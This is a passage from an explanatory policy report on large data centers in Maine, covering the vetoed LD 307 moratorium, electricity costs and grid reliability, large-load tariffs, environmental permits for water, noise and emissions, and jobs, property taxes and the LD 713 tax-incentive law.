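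The laboratory's finding is limited evidence about household bills in 2026. Most of the rise in PJM's capacity price came after 2024. The average price for all customers can also fall when a state gains large users, who tend to pay less per kWh, even if no household's bill changes. Between 2019 and 2024, residential rates rose 27 percent nationally, while commercial and industrial rates rose 19 percent. Low prices may also cause growth in electricity use rather than result from it, since companies that use a lot of electricity look for states with cheap and stable power.

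A second favorable study compared what particular data centers pay with what they cost to serve. It found that in the four states it examined, a typical 100 MW hyperscale center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than the added cost of serving it, and it projected that this surplus would reach $6.1 million by 2030. Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose review had support from Google's charitable arm, cautioned that such benefits require regulators to make data centers pay up front for their own grid upgrades.

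If a 100 MW center in Maine produced the same $3.4 million surplus, and the utilities passed all of it on to customers, the saving would be about 30 cents for each MWh sold in the state. A 30-cent rise in the average wholesale price, less than 1 percent of the $45 in Brattle's illustration, would cancel that saving. Higher supply charges could therefore easily offset a real reduction in grid charges.

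Few studies have yet looked directly at retail prices after a data center arrives. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase across a subset of U.S. counties. E3, a consulting firm, considered the paper too limited to settle the effect of today's large clusters. It also noted that PJM was an exception to the laboratory's finding that growth goes with lower prices.

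Differences in spare capacity would explain the evidence fairly well. Demand growth lowered average prices in places with plenty of spare capacity. In PJM, demand forecasts grew faster than developers could build power plants, and customers paid much more. Maine has spare capacity on its power lines in some places, but it shares its supply of power plants with the rest of New England, so the effect on bills probably depends mainly on how quickly demand grows across the region.

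### New England's forecast, and centers in other states

So far, very little of the national growth in data center demand has reached New England. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, expects large loads of all kinds to add only about 110 MW to peak demand in the 2030s and 130 MW in the 2040s (*ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’*, 2026). These loads would use about 800 GWh a year in the early 2030s, roughly 0.7 percent of the region's current use.

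Only one of the two projects behind that forecast is a data center, a 200 MW proposal in the Boston area; the other is an 85 MW electrification project in Connecticut, according to New Project Media's *ISO-NE debut large-load forecast shows dearth of data center projects*. ISO New England surveyed transmission line owners, then reduced the totals to reflect the chance that a project fails and the share of its maximum load it would use.

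Heating and transportation matter far more than data centers in the region's plans. Modo Energy's *ISO-NE 2046 load forecast* (2026) projects that by 2046 heat pumps will add 12.4 gigawatts to the winter peak and electric vehicles another 5.9 gigawatts. Total demand is projected to grow from 117 million to 160 million MWh. Based on this forecast, data centers would contribute little to New England's need for new power plants.

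The forecast could easily prove too low. It counts only projects of 20 MW or more that have a formal agreement for a transmission study, and neither of the two that qualify is in Maine. The 82 MW Jay project would equal three-quarters of the whole increase that ISO New England expects in the 2030s. A handful of similar projects would push demand above the forecast within a couple of years. PJM's experience also suggests that forecasts can affect prices well before any data center opens.

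LD 307 would have applied only to facilities in Maine. If the 200 MW center near Boston opens, Maine customers will probably pay part of the cost, in several ways:

- The center will raise demand in the energy market that supplies most of Maine. At full load it would use about 1.75 million MWh a year, or 1.5 percent of the region's total. When the lines between Maine and Massachusetts are full, prices in the two states can separate, and more of the increase will stay near Boston.
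- It will add to the demand that the region's capacity market must cover.
- If it leads to upgrades of the shared regional network, Maine will pay a part of them. Maine uses about a tenth of New England's electricity, so its share would be around 10 cents of each dollar if the states divided the cost by use.

Maine customers would not pay for the local wires that serve the Boston center. They could even gain slightly, because Massachusetts customers would pay a larger share of the cost of existing regional lines as their state's load grew. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on Maine, but it is probably small because the forecast includes only one such center.

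Data centers as far away as Virginia or Texas can also affect electricity bills in Maine, because they increase demand for gas, which can raise its price across North America. Gas plants set New England's power price in 81 percent of hours in 2023, weighted by demand. The Brattle study ranked their effect on gas demand below growing gas exports as a near-term cause of higher prices, but said it could become very significant over the long run.

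A large data center raises Maine's wholesale electricity costs wherever in New England it is built, but only a center in Maine can help pay for the state's underused local lines. This weakens the argument that a pause would keep supply prices down. The argument for a pause is stronger when it concerns the cost of local upgrades and of equipment that is later abandoned, because a pause would have prevented utilities from committing to that spending before the state had rules on who pays.

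### Reliability

Tight supply can raise bills, but the more serious risk is that the grid may not have enough power when it is most needed. Victoria Rojo, who supervises load forecasting at ISO New England, told a consumer group in June that large loads can arrive suddenly, concentrate in one area and come online within one or two years. Transmission lines and power plants take many years to build. Rojo listed three possible problems: too few power plants to meet peak demand, congested lines, and unstable voltage.

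A member of Maine's Advisory Council said a data center may want to start operating within about 18 months, while a new power plant takes about five years. Existing plants would have to serve everyone for the roughly three and a half years in between. The council also heard that larger developers often plan about 15 years ahead, which would leave time to build new power plants if the developers shared their plans early.

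The gap is already affecting PJM's safety margin. A recent auction left PJM 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target, and it attributed nearly all of the recent growth in forecast demand to data centers. It now plans to let some large loads connect on the condition that it can cut them off, or switch them to their own backup generators, during emergencies. This protects other customers from blackouts, though running the generators can cause problems for people living nearby.

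Centers that train AI models pose a separate problem because their load swings rapidly, and a grid must match supply and demand from moment to moment. If a site of several hundred megawatts drops off at once, other equipment has to absorb the difference. The effect depends partly on the size of the grid, so a load that would barely affect southern New England's grid could matter more on northern Maine's separate system, where the proposed center at Loring would connect.

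Federal policy may widen the gap between data centers' demand for power and the available supply. On June 18, FERC agreed to let large users connect to the grid more quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Federal regulators back Trump's plan to speed power* (2026). As part of that action, it ordered ISO New England to defend its existing rules for large loads or change them. The grid operator planned to ask for 90 more days to respond, Winne told Maine's council. Faster connections are useful where a region has spare power, but elsewhere they add demand sooner without adding supply.

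### Large-load tariffs

Many states have tried to deal with these costs through a large-load tariff, a set of special utility terms for very big customers. By February 2026, 33 utilities in 25 states had adopted one, according to a report that the North Carolina radio station WFDD (2026) covered. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) considers the newest of these tariffs the strongest tool available against the cost of failed projects. It describes a Maryland bill from 2025 that died in committee but contained most of the usual terms:

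- The customer could take up to four years to reach its full load, and then had to stay for 20 more.
- It would pay for at least 90 percent of the capacity it had reserved, even if it used less.
- If it left after the tenth year, it would owe an exit fee equal to ten years of minimum charges.
- It would provide collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it had strong credit and plenty of cash.
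- If it canceled the project or delayed it by more than a year, it would repay what the utility had spent on construction.

If the utility in the invented example charged the data center for the $30 million in yearly upgrades, on top of the ordinary rate, the other customers' charge would fall back to about 8.5 cents. With a 90 percent minimum on the upgrade charge, the data center would owe at least $27 million a year even if its servers sat idle, and the exit fee on that charge alone would be $270 million. The utility would need the collateral because a bankrupt company can't pay an exit fee.

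Tariffs work best for equipment that clearly serves one customer. It is much harder to prove that a data center caused a regional transmission upgrade that also benefits other customers. One member of Maine's council objected that a tariff usually applies the same terms everywhere, even though a data center's effect on the grid depends on its location.

Philip Bartlett, the PUC's chair, told the council that individual contracts might suit Maine for that reason. A contract can reflect the costs of a particular site, but it can also hide a discount. A report that Rivera Rivota and colleagues reviewed found that many data centers elsewhere have confidential contracts, so consumer advocates cannot check whether the data centers cover their costs. A public tariff with site-specific charges would probably be safer, if regulators have the staff to calculate the charges. In May, the Maine Department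 of Energy Resources asked the PUC to find out what minimum charges, exit fees and financial guarantees Maine's utilities already require.

The Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group that supported LD 307, wanted regulators to treat AI data centers as a separate class of customer, as Minnesota does with very large users. Each project would have to undergo an analysis of its effect on ratepayers and pay for the grid upgrades it needs.

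### Bring-your-own-generation rules

Even a perfect tariff for power lines does not affect the wholesale electricity market, so some regulators want data centers to bring their own generation, meaning build or pay for enough new power plants to match their demand. The plants need to be new because a data center that contracts with an existing nuclear or hydroelectric plant takes that supply away from other customers. Supply is then as tight as if the data center had bought its power on the wholesale market.

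PJM's market monitor has recommended such a rule. It would limit or remove the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers, but not the effect of data centers already operating, according to the American Public Power Association. For companies that can't supply their own generation, Bowring proposed a separate capacity auction with 15-year contracts, so that the data centers that caused the high prices would pay them.

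Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March to protect consumers from price increases their data centers cause. Bowring said they could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because its single auction charges everyone for the added demand. In July, President Trump added governors and electricity companies to the pledge, but it remained voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026).

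The rules also have practical problems. A data center that opens in 18 months will still draw on existing plants until its own are ready, unless the state makes it wait or cut its use at peak times. New gas plants would add supply but leave the region more exposed to gas prices. The Natural Resources Council wanted all of the supply to be new clean energy, which would avoid that exposure but may require storage or backup when there is little wind or sun. A distant power plant may also need new transmission lines.

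Maine could place these conditions on data centers in the state. To apply them to one in Massachusetts, it would have to persuade ISO New England and FERC to change the regional rules, as Cunningham suggested to the council.

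## Water, noise and emissions under existing Maine law

LD 307's supporters also made an environmental case for the pause. Maine Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, wrote in *Governor Mills Vetoes Bill to Pause Large Scale AI Data Center Development* (2026) that one goal of the bill was to minimize effects on water, land use and pollution. In the veto letter from the Office of the Governor of Maine, Mills called the state's environmental permitting standards "stringent and comprehensive" but still considered a moratorium appropriate because of the effects of massive data centers in other states. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if Maine's permits are as strict as Mills wrote, damage in states with weaker rules is poor evidence of what would happen in Maine.

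The Maine Data Center Advisory Council devoted its second meeting, on June 23, 2026, to what those permits cover. In a survey for the meeting, 31 people rated nine environmental concerns from 1 (low) to 5 (high). All nine averaged above 4. Water supply was highest at 4.90, followed by cooling water discharge at 4.67, and noise averaged 4.20. The respondents chose to take part, so the results don't represent all Maine residents.

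### How cooling trades water for electricity

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, divide the removal of that heat into two stages. First, air or a liquid carries it away from the servers, which uses up no water. Then the building has to release it outdoors, and this is where designs differ:

- In an evaporative system, some of the water in a cooling tower evaporates and takes the heat with it. The operator has to keep replacing that water.
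- In a closed loop, the same water circulates through sealed pipes while fans blow the heat into the outside air. This uses very little water, but the fans need more power, as do the chillers that may have to help on hot days.

Among the 12 large companies that Han and colleagues examined, average water consumption in 2024 ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters for each kWh the computers used. At those rates, a data center whose computers draw 20 MW all year, or 175.2 million kWh, would evaporate about 2.8 million to 63 million gallons a year, or 140,000 to 3.1 million gallons per megawatt.

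Homer, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory engineer, gave the council a higher range of 0.5 to 6 million gallons a year per megawatt. One of the two sources for that range dates from 2016 and describes individual cooling systems, while the 2024 figures average all of a company's sites. Both ranges suggest that the choice of cooling system affects water use more than the size of the center does.

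Cooling a data center with less water generally uses more electricity. At one company's sites in Nevada, a center that mostly avoided evaporative cooling used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more energy for the same computing than one that relied on it. If the 20 MW example needs 22 MW in total with evaporative cooling, it would need 23.4 to 24.2 MW without it. Over a year, the difference is 12,300 to 19,700 MWh, about what 1,900 to 3,000 Maine households use. The difference would probably be smaller in Maine, where outside air is cold enough to cool the equipment for more of the year.

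The trade-off between electricity and water use is much steeper on the hottest days. Technology companies report that evaporative cooling can cut a data center's electricity use by 25 to 35 percent, with the greatest benefit at summer peaks. A center also needs the most water on those days, and its peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A center with modest annual water use can therefore still strain a town's water system during a hot summer week.

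The term "closed loop" can also mislead. One large center under construction in Indiana recirculates water past its servers, but the company has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for outdoor evaporative cooling in extreme heat. A town promised closed-loop cooling would still need to know how the building releases its heat and the most water it could take in a day.

The developer at Loring planned to use immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. According to Foley Hoag's *Data Center Deployment in Maine*, this would eliminate water use for cooling. It would also leave the operator with large amounts of used fluid to dispose of.

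### The permits a large data center already needs

Maine has no permit specifically for data centers, so officials at the June 23 meeting went through the general rules that apply to any large development. The gaps listed in the last column come partly from the council's discussion and partly from the limits of the rules.

| Effect | Existing permit or rule | When it applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
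| Building and paving | State site permit | More than 20 acres disturbed, or more than 3 acres of new hard surface | Compact projects and reused buildings |
| Wetlands, streams and wildlife habitat | Natural Resources Protection Act permit, and federal review of wetland filling | Work in, over or next to a protected natural resource | Farmland |
| River and lake water | Limits that preserve seasonal flows and water levels | Direct withdrawals, with extra rules above 2 million gallons a day | Water from a town system |
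| Groundwater | State permit for a "significant groundwater well" | Pumping above a daily or weekly amount | Smaller wells |
| Wastewater | State discharge license, or an agreement with a treatment plant | Any pollutant, including heat | Water lost to evaporation |
| Generators and cooling towers | State air emissions license | Depends on the fuel-burning equipment and potential emissions | Emissions from distant power plants |
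| Noise | State site rules or local zoning | Depends on the site permit and the town | Low-frequency sound, and towns with weak zoning |
| Cooling fluids and old equipment | Hazardous waste and spill rules | Depends on what the waste contains | Money set aside for cleanup if the owner fails |

### Water supply and wastewater

The rules are strictest for a developer that draws its own water. Maine limits withdrawals from rivers and lakes to protect aquatic life, so a data center might have to cut its use during a drought. A center that pumps groundwater within 500 feet of a wetland, stream, large pond or neighbor's well needs a permit once it takes 50,000 gallons in a day or 75,000 in a week. Farther away, it needs a permit once it takes 144,000 gallons in a day or 216,000 in a week.

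A 20 MW center at the low end of Homer's range would use about 192,000 gallons of water a week. It would need a permit near a neighbor's well but not at a more isolated site, provided its use stayed steady. At the high end, it would use 2.3 million gallons a week and need a permit anywhere.

These permits apply to wells and intakes in rivers and lakes, while data centers in the United States mostly buy treated water from public systems. Water utilities must still follow the state's limits on their own sources, but none of the permits in the table would directly limit how much water a data center could buy from a utility.

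A single data center could use all of a small town's spare water treatment capacity, leaving none for a new factory or housing. Han and colleagues estimate that a center with 100 MW of computers and evaporative cooling needs the right to draw 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons on its peak day, which scales down to 100,000 to 500,000 gallons for 20 MW. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 501 to 3,300 people had 340,000 gallons a day of spare treatment capacity.

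Old mill sites can support more water use. The state license for the Jay mill allows it to discharge 26 million gallons a day, ten times the peak demand of a 100 MW evaporative data center. The comparison is a little too favorable to data centers, because they evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take, while other users of public water systems consume about 12 percent on average and return the rest. Even so, it suggests that a data center at a former mill on a big river is unlikely to run short of water.

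Maine regulates wastewater more completely than water use. As water evaporates in a cooling tower, it leaves minerals behind, so the operator must drain some of the remaining water. That water can contain metals, chlorides, and chemicals that prevent corrosion or kill bacteria. To release it into a river, a developer needs a state license that limits the water's temperature and requires monthly monitoring. Processing the license takes 210 to 270 days and includes a 30-day public comment period on the draft. A developer that sends the water to the local sewage plant needs an agreement on treating it beforehand.

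People also worried about cooling fluids because some contain PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that have already contaminated land and water in Maine. State law will prohibit PFAS in immersion fluids starting in 2032. Until then, operators may use fluids that contain them but must test the used fluid and dispose of it under the waste rules.

### Noise and small sites

Cooling fans run day and night, so a sound that neighbors would tolerate from a daytime factory may keep them awake. Maine can regulate this noise through the site permit, under a state noise rule, and can require walls, quieter equipment or more distance from homes. By contrast, Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection does not regulate data center noise, according to its *DEP’s Oversight of Data Center Development*.

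Low-frequency sound is harder to control. Infrasound is sound below about 20 hertz, too low for most people to hear, though some feel it as pressure or vibration. The usual decibel scale gives low frequencies little weight, so a data center could meet an ordinary noise limit and still produce a strong hum. Separate limits for each frequency band would work better. Officials listed such limits as one tool, and council members suggested considering specific requirements for noise and infrasound.

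The larger weakness is that the site permit depends on acreage. A large single-company data center, which draws at least 20 MW, covers 50,000 to 100,000 square feet, according to Homer's slides. On one floor, that is 1.1 to 2.3 acres. With a short driveway and a small parking lot, the project could stay under the three-acre limit and avoid state site review, even though LD 307 would have treated it as a large data center.

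A center inside an existing building could avoid it even more easily. The 24 MW project that Lewiston rejected would have gone inside the historic Bates Mill complex, according to The Maine Monitor's *Maine treads lightly data center expansion*. Such a project adds little hard surface, so it might not need a new site permit unless the property already had a permit that would have to be changed. Regulating noise would then be up to the city.

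Larger cities can write and enforce their own standards, but small towns may struggle to do so. At a listening session in September, Karen Raye, a city councilor in Eastport, said the city had no scientists, engineers or attorneys on staff to judge a proposed underwater data center nearby (Budion, 2026, *Mainers tell advisory council they're concerned about data centers*). Sachs, who sponsored LD 307, urged the advisory council to allow no exemptions from environmental review, "regardless of megawatt size or square footage". That would close the acreage gap, but it would also put very small server facilities through a process meant for big developments.

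Farmland protection is another gap in the land rules. Senator Stacy Brenner, who is president of Maine Farmland Trust, asked for protections like those the Legislature passed in 2023 for farmland facing solar development.

### Generators and greenhouse gases

A data center needs backup power within moments of an outage. A 20 MW center would need at least ten 2 MW diesel generators to back up its full load. Operators also run the generators regularly to test them. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles that can harm the lungs.

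Maine's air rules cover data centers' diesel generators fairly well. The generators must meet Tier 4, the strictest federal standard for this type of engine. When the Maine Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) reviews a license, it models the new emissions together with those of other nearby sources, which matters where several data centers share an industrial park. A data center that built its own gas-fired power plant would also need a license for it.

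How long the generators run may matter more than how many there are. Hoffman told the council that some data centers are installing a lot of on-site generation so they can use less grid power when the grid is under strain. If the generators burn diesel or gas, people nearby breathe the exhaust. Regulators would need to know about such an arrangement before setting the emission limits.

Maine law controls greenhouse gases much less tightly. Any facility with an air license must report its emissions every year, but the reporting rule doesn't require it to reduce them. Most of a data center's emissions usually come from the power plants that supply it, and Maine's target for gross emissions counts only emissions inside the state. If a data center in Maine caused a gas plant in Massachusetts to run more, the extra emissions would not count toward that target, although Maine's clean energy requirements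 could offset some of the increase.

### Whether the gaps justified a pause

Council members disagreed about how much these gaps mattered. According to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council's account of the June 23 discussion, one view was that existing rules were comprehensive and would address many aspects of data center development. There was also a warning that the council should check that any gap was genuine before adding more complexity. Some members thought industry-specific rules might be useful because the federal government had recently cut back environmental protections. DEP staff answered that Maine's own rules were robust. They cited the state's legal definition of its waters, which includes all surface and underground water and does not narrow when the federal definition does.

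That example answers the concern about which waters Maine can protect. It does not show whether the state has the right standards for data centers' many fans and generators, which was the other reason for wanting industry-specific rules. Maine also relies partly on federal standards for generator engines, hazardous waste and large cooling water intakes, which federal changes could weaken.

The public was also divided. Brett Brockway, a founder of Maine Vision 2040, which favors AI development in the state, told the council to enforce existing environmental laws and not "create another layer of bureaucracy". By December, the council's draft report called for thorough protections, Budion reported.

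Maine already requires developers to get state approval before they fill a wetland, drain a stream or release hot water into a river. This weakens the broad claim that the state needed a pause to avoid serious environmental damage. Existing law has narrower gaps, most of which the state could probably close by changing the site permit's threshold, adding a low-frequency noise standard and reviewing large purchases of town water.

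A moratorium would have helped mainly by keeping projects from being licensed before new rules took effect. A developer that applied for a discharge license in July 2026 could have had it by the following spring and gone ahead under the old rules, because an ordinary law passed in the 2027 session might not take effect until September. Maine had so few proposals that this risk applied to only a handful of sites, but a noisy or water-intensive center could operate for decades.

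Even as a temporary measure, the bill's 20 MW threshold was a poor guide to environmental harm. LD 307 would have allowed a 19 MW center with the highest rate of water use in the 2024 company figures, which would evaporate more than 50 million gallons a year. It would have stopped a 60 MW center with the lowest rate, even though that center would evaporate only about 8 million gallons a year.

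## Jobs, property taxes and the end of state tax incentives

Opponents of LD 307 argued that former mill towns needed the jobs and tax revenue that a data center could bring. A large data center employs many people during construction but few once it is running. Its main lasting benefit to a town is the property tax on its buildings and computers. How much of that tax a Maine town would keep depends on state exemptions, the town's agreements with the developer, and the formula for state school aid. In April 2026, a separate law, LD 713, made new data centers ineligible for Maine's two main business tax incentives.

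### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Alex Hubbard, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reviewed the national evidence for the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on August 13, 2026. According to the council's slides from the meeting, data centers provide few jobs per megawatt compared with other industrial users, and claims of "thousands of permanent jobs" have not held up. Data centers also provide few jobs per dollar invested. The Jay developers promised at least 100 permanent jobs from a $550 million project, or up to $5.5 million per job.

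The most favorable evidence Hubbard cited was a 2026 Brookings Institution study of 770 facilities. In counties that gained their first large data center, total employment, including jobs at other local businesses, rose 4 to 5 percent over five to six years. The researchers also found that simpler methods overstate the effect about threefold, which is a good reason to distrust most developers' forecasts. A typical Maine project might raise employment less than the study's average, since colocation centers, as Hubbard noted, bring far less growth in computing jobs than hyperscale sites.

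This comparison should give some weight to construction work. Jason Shedlock, president of the Maine Building Trades, a union organization, complained to lawmakers in March that talk of permanent jobs ignores the construction industry, according to NHPR's *Maine bill blocks data centers from state tax breaks* (2026). If a project employed 400 builders for two years and then 40 permanent staff for 20 years, each group would do 800 person-years of work, so counting only the permanent staff would leave out half the employment. But the construction work would end after two years, so a town couldn't plan its future around it.

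The jobs pay fairly well. Hubbard reported median pay of $60,890 to $114,620 in Maine for the main occupations involved, compared with $51,430 for all workers in the state. Many of the people who could fill these jobs already work in Maine, including about 3,780 electricians. That helps local workers, but it also means some of the jobs would not be new employment for the state. A project that needed 300 electricians at once would take about 8 percent of the state's electricians. Elsewhere, regions without enough trained workers brought them in, and local employers had to compete on wages during construction.

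### What a town can tax

A Maine town taxes property at a rate per $1,000 of assessed value. It taxes a data center's land and buildings like any others, but the center's equipment may be worth more than the buildings. Equipment loses value quickly, but operators usually replace servers every three to five years, so the taxable value keeps recovering as long as the center stays in business.

Loudoun County, Virginia, collected $895 million in property tax from data centers in 2025 and has cut homeowners' tax rate ten years in a row. It has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, so it's a poor guide to what one project could do for a Maine town. Hubbard offered Quincy, Washington, a town of about 8,000, as a closer match. Seven data center facilities pay 57 percent of local taxes there, and the town has built a $65 million high school. Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29 to 13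 percent over two decades, though Hubbard cautioned that other factors contributed. These figures come from Microsoft, which has data centers in Quincy.

Two state programs affect how much tax a company pays on equipment in Maine:

- The Business Equipment Tax Exemption (BETE) frees the equipment from property tax, and the state reimburses the town for half of the lost revenue.
- Business Equipment Tax Reimbursement (BETR) lets the town collect the tax, and the state then refunds the company.

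Under the Maine Legislature's *§691. Definitions; exemption limitations*, BETE covers property attached to a building if a company uses it mainly for its particular trade. It does not cover land or ordinary parts of a building. Before LD 713, servers would clearly have qualified and their cooling equipment probably would have too, but the building's ordinary heating system would not.

### An invented example

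The numbers in this example are made up, except for BETE's 50 percent reimbursement. Suppose a 20 MW data center opens in a town with a property tax rate of $15 per $1,000. The yearly tax is $1.5 million on its $100 million of land and buildings and $3 million on its $200 million of equipment.

| Treatment of the equipment | Town receives | Company pays after any refund | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
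| Exempt under BETE | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Taxed in full | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | Nothing |
| Taxed, with a full refund under BETR | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |

Serving the data center would cost the town little. Hubbard estimated that host towns collect $8 to $26 for every $1 of services that data centers use, before tax breaks and changes in school aid. Applied to what this town would collect if it taxed everything in full, those ratios imply that services would cost roughly $170,000 to $560,000 a year.

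The effect on school aid is larger. Maine calculates what each school district needs to spend, sets a required local share based on property values, and pays the rest. When a data center raises a town's property value, the required local share rises and the state contributes less. If that share is $6 for every $1,000 of value, an extra $300 million in value would cost the town $1.8 million a year in state aid, provided its schools were receiving at least that much. The gain from full taxation would then shrink from $4.5 million to $2.7 million.

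That could still lower residents' taxes noticeably. Suppose the town's other property is worth $500 million and raised $7.5 million a year before the data center arrived. The town would then need $9.3 million to cover the same budget and replace the lost aid, not counting the cost of extra services, but it could spread that over $800 million of property. The rate would fall from $15 to about $11.63 per $1,000, and the tax on a home assessed at $200,000 would drop from $3,000 to about $2,325.

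The town would also depend on one company for more than a third of its tax base. If the company kept the center open but stopped replacing its servers, and the equipment's value fell to $50 million, the tax on the equipment would fall by three-quarters. Hubbard recommended that each town analyze revenue, service costs and school aid for itself before approving a project.

### Agreements between towns and developers

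A town can change these results through tax increment financing (TIF). The town creates a district around the project and sets aside some or all of the tax on the new property value for approved development costs. It can also agree to return part of that tax to the developer. Maine doesn't count the property value behind the set-aside tax when it calculates school aid, so that value doesn't reduce the town's aid.

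In the example, a TIF covering the whole data center would keep the town from losing $1.8 million a year in school aid. The town could return that amount, 40 percent of the tax, to the developer each year and still have $2.7 million, the same as without a TIF. But it would have to spend the $2.7 million on approved projects and could not simply use it to cut residents' taxes. The state would bear the cost by paying school aid as if the data center did not exist. A TIF can therefore work as a partly state-funded incentive even though the town negotiates it.

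Besides taxes, towns can seek a host community agreement, a binding contract in which a developer may promise money for local projects, limits on water use, job training or fire equipment. The laboratory collected 39 such agreements and packages for the council, with community funds ranging from $25 million to $143 million. Byron, New York, which has fewer than 3,000 people, secured about $25 million over 20 years, while some larger places got far less. This suggests bargaining matters more than a town's size, though people are more likely to publicize generous agreements than poor ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements that towns could use as models.

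Nondisclosure agreements make it harder for residents to judge a deal. In a 2025 survey that Hubbard cited, 25 of 31 local and county officials in Virginia had signed them about data centers. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, approved a land sale for a $3.6 billion campus while an agreement still covered the details. Tucson's City Council later rejected the project 7 to 0, and the county now requires 90 days' public notice before it votes on anything negotiated in secret. People who commented before the August 13 meeting asked whether Maine could ban these agreements and require public hearings before officials finalize a deal.

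### LD 713

LD 713 began as a placeholder bill on taxation. Senator Grohoski, who chaired the Legislature's tax committee, turned it into a bill about data centers, and it passed alongside LD 307. The governor signed LD 713 on April 23, according to the Maine Senate's *Sen. Grohoski champions new Maine law excluding data centers* (2026), and announced the signing the next day along with her veto of the moratorium.

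The law, Public Law 2025, chapter 768, took effect on July 29, 2026. It closes two programs to data centers that begin operations on or after August 1, 2026:

- BETE, the property tax exemption for equipment.
- The Dirigo business incentives program, a credit against state income tax worth 10 percent of eligible investment in buildings and equipment, plus up to $2,000 for each worker in an approved training program.

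Maine Revenue Services' *2026 Session Legislation Enacted* (2026) explains that a data center "begins operations" only once it has working computers and is processing or storing data. Building the center and installing equipment do not count, so a company could not qualify by breaking ground in July. The Jay project had not opened by August, so it will get neither incentive. Centers running before August keep access to BETE, and they can probably claim it for new servers too, because the cut-off depends on when the center opened.

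Unlike LD 307, the law has no size threshold, so it applies to a 1 MW center as well as a 100 MW one. It makes an exception for computers that support a business whose main activity is something else. A bank's own server facility could therefore keep its exemption, although LD 307 would have covered a large one.

It is less clear whether LD 713 closes BETR to data centers. The Maine Legislature's *§6651. Definitions* makes equipment eligible for BETR only if it is not eligible for BETE. Removing data centers from BETE could therefore make them eligible for refunds under BETR, unless another provision prevents it. BETE already excludes equipment in many stores, and the state has reimbursed the tax on that equipment through BETR. Lawmakers decided in 2026 to phase out those reimbursements from 2028. The official summaries of LD 713 mention only BETE and Dirigo. If new data centers can use BETR,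 the state would pay $3 million a year in the invented example, twice what BETE would have cost it.

Lawmakers expected the law to save the state money. According to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Detail and Notes* (2026), it could increase General Fund revenue, but staff could not estimate when or by how much. The law also told the Department of Economic and Community Development to study which other incentives data centers could use and to report to the tax committee by November 4, 2026. Grohoski's examples included TIFs and economic development grants.

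### The arguments over LD 713

Supporters argued that Maine had designed these programs to reward long-term employment, which data centers rarely provide. *Testimony of Senator Nicole Grohoski introducing LD 713* (2026) cited a Microsoft data center in Illinois that received more than $38 million in tax exemptions and created 20 permanent jobs, or about $1.9 million per job. Hubbard's slides included a similar national figure of roughly $2 million per job from Good Jobs First, a group that often criticizes business subsidies.

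Towns had their own reason to support the bill. Campbell (2026), in *Testimony of the Maine Municipal Association (MMA) In Support of LD 713*, told the committee that exemptions shift the tax burden onto other property owners. Most of the members the association polled supported excluding data centers from BETE, which towns must run at their own expense.

Maura Pillsbury of the Maine Center for Economic Policy, a research group, argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft can afford to build without state help, as quoted in the center's *Amid mounting concerns, Maine considers excluding data centers from tax breaks* (2026). Those companies can, but they may still choose the state where their costs are lowest, and smaller developers have less money to spare. The incentive matters if it changes where a company builds. In the invented example, BETE was worth $3 million a year to the company. At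 average industrial prices, a 20 MW center would already pay about $8 million a year more for electricity in Maine than in Pennsylvania. Losing BETE makes Maine noticeably less attractive, but keeping it would not have made up for the higher price of power.

Shedlock urged lawmakers to wait, arguing that restoring an incentive is harder than keeping it and that the proposed moratorium would leave few projects to claim one anyway. His second point no longer held after the veto, because developers could go ahead while the state studied the matter.

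Senator Bruce Bickford, a member of the tax committee, moved to reject the bill because of its possible effects on host towns' finances, according to Citizen Portal's *Tax panel debates barring commercial data centers from BEDI and Dirigo incentives* (2026), an AI-written summary of a committee session. His worry has some basis, because taxing equipment in full raises a town's official wealth and so reduces its school aid. In most cases, though, the extra tax should exceed the lost aid. A later attempt to kill the bill failed in the Senate, 14 to 20 (Maine Senate, *Roll Call #949*, 2026).

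### Incentives in other states

Many states instead offered data centers tax exemptions, often from sales tax. The cost grew much faster than officials expected. Grohoski told the committee that Texas gave up more than $1 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with an original estimate of $130 million. Georgia's cost rose from $10 million to $625 million within a few years, and Illinois's rose from $10 million to $370 million in four years.

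These figures overstate the net loss, because some companies would not have built in those states without the exemptions. They also come from states with much larger data center industries than Maine's. But they show the risk of an uncapped exemption, which costs the state more with every new data center and every replacement of servers.

Evidence is mixed on whether states recover the taxes they give up. *Wisconsin could make up taxes lost to data center incentives* (Schulz, 2026) reports that finding from the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research group. *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks* (Beck and Cassel, 2026) reported in December that a new study lacked the evidence to determine the full financial effect of Indiana's tax breaks. States that do not collect data on jobs and taxes from the start may never learn what their incentives achieved.

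Grohoski testified that by March 2026, Virginia, Georgia, Maryland, Oklahoma, Nebraska and South Dakota were reconsidering or rolling back their incentives. The decision was easier for Maine than for states with big data center industries because lawmakers did not have to take money away from any company that had already built in the state. No data center was using the Dirigo program when Grohoski introduced the bill, and the law left existing centers' BETE benefits alone.

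## How the bill passed the Legislature

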